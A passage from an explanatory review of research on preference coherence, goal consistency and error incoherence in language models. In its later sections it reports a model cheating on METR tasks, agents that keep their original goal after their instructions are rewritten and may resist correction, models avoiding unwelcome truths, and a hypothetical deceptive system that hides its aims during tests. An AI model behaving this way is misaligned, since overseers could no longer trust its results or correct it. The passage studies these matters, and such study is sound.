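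More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between general ability and cycle rate for the questions. But some models strongly favoured the option in one position. If the order of each pair is random, a model that always picks the first option gives random answers, and a quarter of its triples form cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for professional work. The correlation for professional work is too small to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

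Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model with circular choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the concern is exploitation, since anyone who controls the order of the options can steer such a model. The cause matters more when the question is whether values emerge with scale. Some of the improvement with scale seems to arise because weak models barely respond to the content of the options, and a model can overcome this fault without acquiring new values.

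### Improving one outcome at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, except in unusual cases. They therefore tested whether preferences carry over to outcomes that differ from the originals in only one respect.

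They kept only the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* that had a single feature that could get steadily better or worse. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps with the original outcome in the middle. A ladder about owning a generator, for instance, might run from a very poor machine to an excellent one.

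Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked all 146, of which 100 passed. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher of two steps at least 95 per cent of the time, put all seven steps in the right order when given them together, and found no strong evidence that anything else varied between most of the steps.

Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with the same 30 statements about other subjects, ten times in each order. This gave a series of seven win rates for each ladder and statement. A win rate is the share of trials in which the model preferred the step to the statement. A series is strictly ordered if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Each model produced 3,000 series.

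An average of 59.5 per cent of series were strictly ordered across 16 configurations, with a model counted twice if it was tested both with and without reasoning. The lowest score, 10.1 per cent, came from a base model trained only to predict text, which the researchers scored by a different method. Without that model, the average is 62.8 per cent and the range is 25.3 to 80.1 per cent.

Confusion about which step was better explains little of this. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. A typical failure therefore looks like a cycle in which the model prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to an unrelated statement, and that same statement to step 5.

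The ladder test is harder than the test that found almost no cycles in large models, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. A series also counts as strictly ordered only if all six transitions between its steps are in order. If each transition were in order 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 61 per cent of series would be strictly ordered. The average score is therefore consistent with roughly one transition in twelve being out of order.

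Less strict measures support the reading that the models respond to the improvements, but not reliably enough to keep every step in order. On average, a curve that either never falls or never rises could account for about 93 per cent of the variation in the win rates. 77.2 per cent of series had a statistically significant upward trend. For about 95 per cent of ladders, knowing the step also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back from the analysis.

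Preferential gaps are another possible explanation. A model with such a gap between a generator and a change in the minimum wage could pick the generator at step 4 and the minimum wage change at step 5. The test counts this as a failure because it treats every forced choice as a preference. Ajayi and colleagues found that the models chose decisively, with most win rates near 0 or 100 per cent, but this doesn't rule out gaps. They ran the models at a setting that makes them give their most probable answer almost every time, so even an arbitrary choice would look decisive.

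### Flat curves pass the test

A model can also pass the ladder test if its win rate stays the same at every step of the ladder, because the rate never falls. The table shows some invented series of win rates.

| How the model chooses | Win rates from step 1 to step 7 (%) | Strictly ordered? |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to every improvement | 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75, 90 | Yes |
| Responds, with one dip | 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75, 90 | No |
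| Always picks the statement | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| Always answers "A" | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | Yes |

The last model would score 100 per cent on the whole test without reading the options. Its choices among any three outcomes would depend entirely on the order in which they appeared.

Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, with 80.1 per cent of its series in strict order, but only 58.0 per cent showed a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. So at least 22 per cent of its series were in strict order without a significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat.

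A flat series can be reasonable, since a model might prefer a cure for a major disease to any generator, however good. Opus 4.6 did recognise the improvements within a ladder, ranking two steps correctly in 98.2 per cent of comparisons. Its flat curves could mean that it values some subjects much more than others, or that it ignores the improvement when the other option concerns a different subject. The strict ordering score can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, we would need ladders and statements close enough in value that a sensible chooser would switch partway up the ladder.

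### Reasoning, size and ability

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Strictly ordered, no reasoning | Strictly ordered, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
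| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict ordering score of five of the six models, most of all for the three versions of GPT-5.4. But it also made upward trends less common in all six, so some of the gain may come from flatter series instead of better ordered ones. With reasoning, the models' choices also became easier to predict from the step and the statement together, but that would happen whether the series were flatter or better ordered.

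Other evidence suggests that reasoning does help. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that those with reasoning enabled complied more consistently. Reasoning also pushed models towards maximising expected value when the prompt gave them no goal. But when the prompt asked these models to simulate even mild fear, they never gambled, however good the odds. Emotional prompts and direct changes to the models' internal activity both slightly reduced compliance with the axioms.

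Size had no consistent effect on the ladders. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the mid-sized one did best, with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more consistent. They could look for this pattern in only one model family, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

Three of their models also appear in the study by Wang and colleagues, who list two general measures of each model's ability, compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. We can therefore compare ability with consistency directly for these models.

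| Model | General ability | Coding ability | Series strictly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | 12 | 5 | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 53 | 48 | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 57 | 57 | 58.6% |

GPT-5.4 scores almost five times as high as the small Llama model on general ability and more than eleven times as high on coding, but no higher on strict ordering. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is less exact, because Ajayi and colleagues limited GPT-5.4's answers to 200 tokens (short pieces of text) and Opus 4.6's to 3,000, which may have affected how much each could reason.

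More capable models did do better at the simpler task of comparing two steps of the same ladder. GPT-5.4 with reasoning got every such comparison right on 85 ladders, while Llama 3.1 8B did so on 34. Greater capability seems to make models better at ranking outcomes that differ in one respect, but not clearly better at weighing that respect against something unrelated. The argument from exploitation depends on the ability to make such trade-offs, since an assistant has to trade money against time at a consistent rate to avoid wasting either.

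The scores also varied by subject. With reasoning, 89 per cent of series about life and species were strictly ordered, compared with 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from, which are deeper on religion than on saving lives. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it covers only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

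### Prices that don't add up

Some software uses a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for something, based on a description of what the person likes, and then uses the estimates to choose on that person's behalf. The model can get these amounts wrong even if it ranks the options correctly.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to £330 for the direct flight, which costs £240, and up to £260 for the one-stop, which costs £150. The traveller would gain £90 from the direct flight and £110 from the one-stop, so the one-stop is better by £20. We can also ask the model how much the price of the direct flight would have to change to make the two offers equally good. The answer should be a fall of £20. If the answer is instead a rise of £15, the two methods lead to different bookings.

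In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six models, using flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They wrote three descriptions of a customer's preferences for each kind of purchase. They asked every question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation, then looked for the set of values, one for each item, that best reproduced all the average answers.

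No single set of values fitted the answers of any model across the whole test. Five models failed for all nine combinations of purchase and customer, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four. (Qwen's better result is probably not a sign of greater consistency. Its answers about flights and hotels were the furthest from any single set of values, so they may simply have varied too much for the test to detect lasting disagreements.)

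The size of the disagreement matters more than its existence, because with enough repetitions a test will detect even a difference of a few pence. The typical error after fitting the best values was 2 to 5 per cent of the price for flights, 2 to 6 per cent for apartments and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. When Ford and colleagues compared the two ways of valuing a pair of offers, as in the example of the flights, they found a statistically clear disagreement in 42 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The two ways clearly ranked the offers in opposite orders in 2 to 12.5 per cent of cases.

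Another test compared a direct estimate of the difference in value between two offers with the sum of estimates for the steps between them. For example, the value of changing from an overnight flight to a direct one should equal the value of changing from overnight to one-stop plus the value of changing from one-stop to direct. Models failed this test in 6 to 69 per cent of cases. In a small additional experiment, the sums were further from the direct estimates when the researchers divided a change into eight or sixteen steps than when they divided it into two.

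These results concern a model's judgements about somebody else, so we can learn little from them about any preferences of its own. Ford and colleagues also assume that an extra pound is worth the same whatever the price, which would be false for a traveller with a strict budget. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the study had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether the models did worse than the customers they stood in for.

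### Options that should make no difference

Models choose much more consistently when the options are simple and they are given the relevant numbers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, from July 2026, tested 12 models on choices between investments, describing each investment by its expected return and a measure of its risk. Every model was averse to risk, to different degrees. When one investment had a higher expected return and a lower risk than another, every model favoured it. Eleven models ranked at least 95 per cent of the tested triples of investments transitively, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 86 per cent of them.

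Most models did badly on two other tests. In one, both options were the same investment under different labels. An unbiased model would choose each label half the time, but nine of the 12 models chose one label almost every time. This bias does no harm when the options are identical, and the researchers corrected for it in most of the other tests by averaging over both orders of the options.

The second test added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, so it should not affect how often a model chooses the first investment relative to the second. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the models' scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. A score of 0.3, roughly that of GPT-4o, corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about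 5.7. With that change, a model that had chosen the first two investments equally often would choose one of them 85 per cent of the time.

The added option usually changed the strength of a preference without reversing it, so it matters mainly when two options are close. But if the assistant is undecided between two flights, an airline might still influence the choice by listing a third that is slower and more expensive than both. This takes no series of trades, so a model can be influenced this way even if its preferences contain no cycle.

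The study's test of completeness was weaker than the axiom, since it checked only whether a model picked one of the offered labels. The study also didn't mix lotteries as the independence axiom requires. Its results therefore support transitivity in simple choices, but they don't establish that the models' preferences are coherent.

When there are no such numbers to compare, a single ranking may be the wrong description. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than one. Combining rankings can produce a cycle even if no single ranking contains one, as majority voting did with the assistant's three components. If a model answered each question with a randomly chosen one of those three rankings, it would make each choice in that cycle two thirds of the time.

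In that study, models compared jokes and chose whom to sacrifice in moral dilemmas, but they also compared populations and radioactive half-lives, where there are correct answers. Any cycle in a model's answers about populations must come from how it recalls or compares facts, and the same process might cause some of the cycles in its stated values.

### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when doing so would bring about an outcome they prefer.

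They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities they fitted predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. A single ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still fail on close comparisons. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, was about as predictable as the others, at 94.3 per cent, but without reasoning it kept only 54.1 per cent of its series in the ladder test strictly ordered.

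The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

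Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions, to check that the models could produce better work and that the judges would notice.

| Difference between the two prompts | Judges favoured the first | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
| A request for extra effort instead of none | 76.8% | 25 |
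| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model | 61.2% | 10 |

If the preferred outcomes had no effect, the first figure would be 50 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The models evidently had room to improve, since they did better work when asked directly, but they didn't improve when success would bring about something they had said they preferred.

One explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. Another is that training has taught them to do equally good work whoever benefits, as we would want a human translator to do. The results for harmful causes count somewhat against the first explanation. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the models that didn't refuse wrote worse entries than they did with no sponsor, and the judges preferred the sponsored entries only 40.5 per cent of the time. So even a fictional consequence can affect the work.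 But safety training teaches models to react to harmful requests, so this effect need not come from a general ranking of outcomes.

Stated preferences may predict what a model recommends or agrees to do better than they predict how well it does it. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* As Zhou and Ackerman report, the models' preferences matched the donations they advised and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence is closer to effort than to advice, so the absence of an effect on writing may not extend to longer tasks in which a model can decide when to stop.

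The choices that Wang and colleagues observed count as behaviour because the models had to carry them out. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. All else being equal, they would choose a different question over one of these about 86 per cent of the time.

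Developers have little reason to train models to avoid tedious work or unwelcome truths, so these preferences may be unintended. They would matter if an assistant decided which of a company's requests to handle first, but much less if it worked through them in order, unless it also did the less preferred ones badly. Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt that it would do them badly.

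Predictions of a model's behaviour based on its answers to questions can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to estimate how much they cared about their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then used these estimates to predict how the models would play the final round of several games, where they had no later moves to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted, and the environment often did worse than predicted.

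## Whether more capable models behave more consistently

If a model's answers about its preferences don't reliably predict what it will do, researchers can instead give it the same task many times and compare the results. The argument from exploitation suggests that more capable systems will behave more consistently, at least where inconsistency leaves them worse off. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory of intelligence, named in 2023, implies the opposite. According to this theory, more intelligent agents behave less coherently, where "coherently" means roughly in pursuit of a single, well-defined goal.

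### Ranking sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) restates its design. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody told them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, among AI models and among institutions, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

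The survey measured raters' impressions. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how well it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the critical essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that the first two descriptions favour entities with simple goals, so a thermostat would rate as more coherent than Google. The third is about whether an entity's parts work against each other. An entity with many complicated goals could do badly on the first two and well on the third. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that a clever animal may look incoherent only because people understand fewer of its actions.

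Even if the raters were right, a system can be less coherent without being less effective. Another commenter thought Google was probably better coordinated when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more now.

### Splitting an error in two

Hägele and colleagues replaced impressions with repeated tests. They gave models each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

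error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average response and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual responses differ from that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, or the share of the error that comes from variation between runs. Unlike preference coherence, it concerns only whether a model's mistakes repeat.

Suppose an assistant makes the same booking ten times, and each attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

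| Successful attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

On a single task of this kind, error incoherence equals the success rate. For a set of tasks, we divide the total variance by the total error, so tasks that the model always fails lower the result.

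The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind today's best. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), fixed software bugs in the SWE-bench benchmark, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. On SWE-bench, the researchers scored each unit test as in the table. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version of the split, and two other versions gave similar patterns.

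### Longer reasoning, larger models and pooled answers

The clearest result is that error incoherence was higher on tasks where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this in every model and every kind of task they tested.

One commenter thought the result trivial, because harder tasks take longer and models make more mistakes on them. But making more mistakes doesn't necessarily mean a higher share of variance. In the table, the assistant that fails more often has lower error incoherence. Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each task at their median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

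This still doesn't show that long reasoning makes errors inconsistent, because a model might reason for longer when it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself were the cause, error incoherence should have risen.

Model size had no consistent effect on error incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias shrank with size about as fast as it did elsewhere, while variance shrank much more slowly. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that error incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of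 five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

The paper's abstract emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and incoherence inconsistent, which fits the results better. The results give little support to the hot mess theory as a general law, and none to the idea that size alone makes a model's remaining errors more uniform.

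Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias and variance both start at 0.20, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and error incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent. An assistant could average several estimates of how late a flight will be, but it can't average ticket purchases, which are hard to undo. Hägele and colleagues note that the same is true of many actions in the world.

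### Learning to imitate an optimiser

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser starts somewhere on a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions and takes short downhill steps of fixed length. The surface curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the bottom harder to reach. The models trained on 20,000 of these paths, each 4,096 steps long and written out as digits, and learned to predict the next step from the current position.

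The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each then produced its own paths of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from the average end point to the bottom of the bowl, and variance was the scatter of the end points. (The models always took the step they rated most probable, so the scatter came from the different starting points and not from random choices.)

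Larger models got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so error incoherence rose with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it over a long series of steps.

The critical essay objects that the small models had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were competently pursuing the wrong goal. All the training paths led towards the bottom of the bowl, so the experiment gave the models no rival goal to learn. A defender of the paper replies that the faster fall in bias is still evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimisers, but leaves open how strong this evidence is. The evidence would be stronger if some of the training data had pointed to a second target, since we could then see whether larger models settled on the wrong one.

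### A larger share of a smaller error

Because error incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Here is an invented example.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Newer model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

The newer model's responses vary a fifth as much as the older model's, and its total error is an eighth as large. Most people would call it more consistent. This is the essay's main criticism, and it adds that a rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as perfectly coherent. A reply from the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

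Hägele and colleagues think their results make it more likely that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents, and less likely that they will come from a system steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI system that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They argue partly from theory that a language model moves through an enormous space of possible states, and that almost none of the ways of moving through it optimise a fixed goal. The critical essay replies that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, but training doesn't pick a system at random, and developers are working hard to produce systems that pursue difficult objectives for a long time.

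The other reason is the experiments, but errors on tests with known answers are weak evidence about goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a large bias, probably because it doesn't know the chemistry. Variance doesn't prove that a model lacks goals, either. A model that adopted a different goal in each conversation and pursued each one skilfully would behave very differently between runs. Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal, as when a good player of rock, paper, scissors varies their moves on purpose.

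The paper's defender gave the best argument for a connection. Suppose a system becomes very capable before it acquires the right goal. It would know which action best served the goal it had and would usually take that action, so its failures would look alike. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that this hasn't happened. The critic responded that a deceptive system would look friendly during the measurements, answering test questions correctly whenever it could. Its few errors would be ordinary slips, much like those of an honest system.

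Hägele and colleagues accept part of this. They can measure bias only where they know the correct response, which limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from a target. In one multiple-choice example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every run, but the researchers chose that question because its variance was among the highest.

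They also believe that training in their tasks rewarded what people wanted. When training rewards something else, bias has a second source. An assistant rewarded only for low fares might buy the £5 ticket from the fraudulent website every time. As models improve, variance and failures to meet the training objective should both shrink, but the error from a badly chosen objective would remain. Hägele and colleagues worry that it would then account for most of the total error. So even on their view, very capable systems could fail repeatedly in the same way if developers rewarded the wrong thing.

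### Keeping to an assigned goal

Variation between runs also doesn't show whether an agent keeps the same goal from the beginning of a run to its end. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) directly tested goal drift, which is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it was given. In the main simulation, a language model manages a hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders send messages urging it to care about the environment. The two goals always conflict. When the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share held in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

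GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, drifted over 30 steps of this pressure. Seven newer models or variants showed almost no drift. On this evidence, newer models are much better at keeping to a goal.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps and gave its history to a newer model, which ran the fund for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the messages, continued the older model's drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit.

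In a harder version, the instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the switch and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. This time only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others typically followed the new goal when investing new money, buying profitable stocks, but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget.

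An agent can also be too consistent. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit. This steady behaviour counted as drift because the instructions had changed. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction, and could pursue a bad goal for longer.

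It is unclear how far these results generalise. The researchers ran each stock-trading test ten times, and every decision was a choice between two goals. Most models recovered from an inherited history much better in a second simulation, where they ordered the queue in an emergency room. Menon and colleagues suspect that recovery was easier there because the decisions were simpler. If so, the problem would be worse in ordinary work, where an agent may inherit a long record of someone else's decisions and can go wrong in many more ways.

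### Longer tasks

Success on long tasks is the strongest evidence that models have become better at pursuing a goal over many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single failure ruins it. To succeed half the time, an agent must get each step right about 99.3 per cent of the time. With 1,000 steps, it needs about 99.93 per cent. To succeed as often on a task ten times as long, an agent must therefore fail about a tenth as often at each step, unless it can go back and correct its mistakes.

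METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), these estimates rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

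METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than the people whose times set the scale, and take fewer actions, so a 12-hour task doesn't require 12 hours of steady work from a model. But it does require more than a series of short successes. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of what the agent has already tried.

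Rising time horizons are compatible with the results on error incoherence, because a model can fail less often on long tasks while a larger share of its failures varies from run to run. METR's data also suggest that much of the failure is consistent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it completed the mixed tasks half the time, variance would account for only about 17 per cent of its total error. GPT-5 presumably failed the same tasks every time because it couldn't do them, not because it had a goal of failing.

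A long time horizon also doesn't show which goal the agent was pursuing. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks in June 2026. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. An agent that keeps looking for ways to cheat may be very persistent in pursuing something other than the task its operators intended.

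The tasks also rarely punish mistakes severely, and all of them can be scored automatically, as METR admits and Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that progress is becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

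Estimates from everyday work are much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses internal company data to estimate that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert may be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four. Some of the remaining failures may come from vague requests or missing background knowledge, so we can't attribute the whole gap to models failing to keep to a goal.

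### Training for consistency

Researchers have also begun to train models to be consistent, so past trends with model size may be a poor guide to future systems. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) describes several such methods. One trains a model to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue, by matching either its answers or its internal activity across the two prompts. Others give the model a stable character or keep it close to its usual persona.

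Jhaveri and colleagues expect the pressure towards consistency to grow as tasks get longer. An agent that meets repeated setbacks has to decide whether to persist, change its approach or ask for help, and it will decide better if it can anticipate its own later reactions. Agents that work together also need to predict each other. Personas still drift in long conversations, and models comply with harmful requests more readily the further they are from their usual character.

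This training could stop the assistant from valuing an hour at £50 under one phrasing and £5 under another. Developers would show it both phrasings and reward it for using the same price. But this reward doesn't determine which price the assistant settles on. An assistant that settles on £5 will choose the overnight flight every time, even if the traveller's time is worth £50 an hour. Jhaveri and colleagues note that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones.
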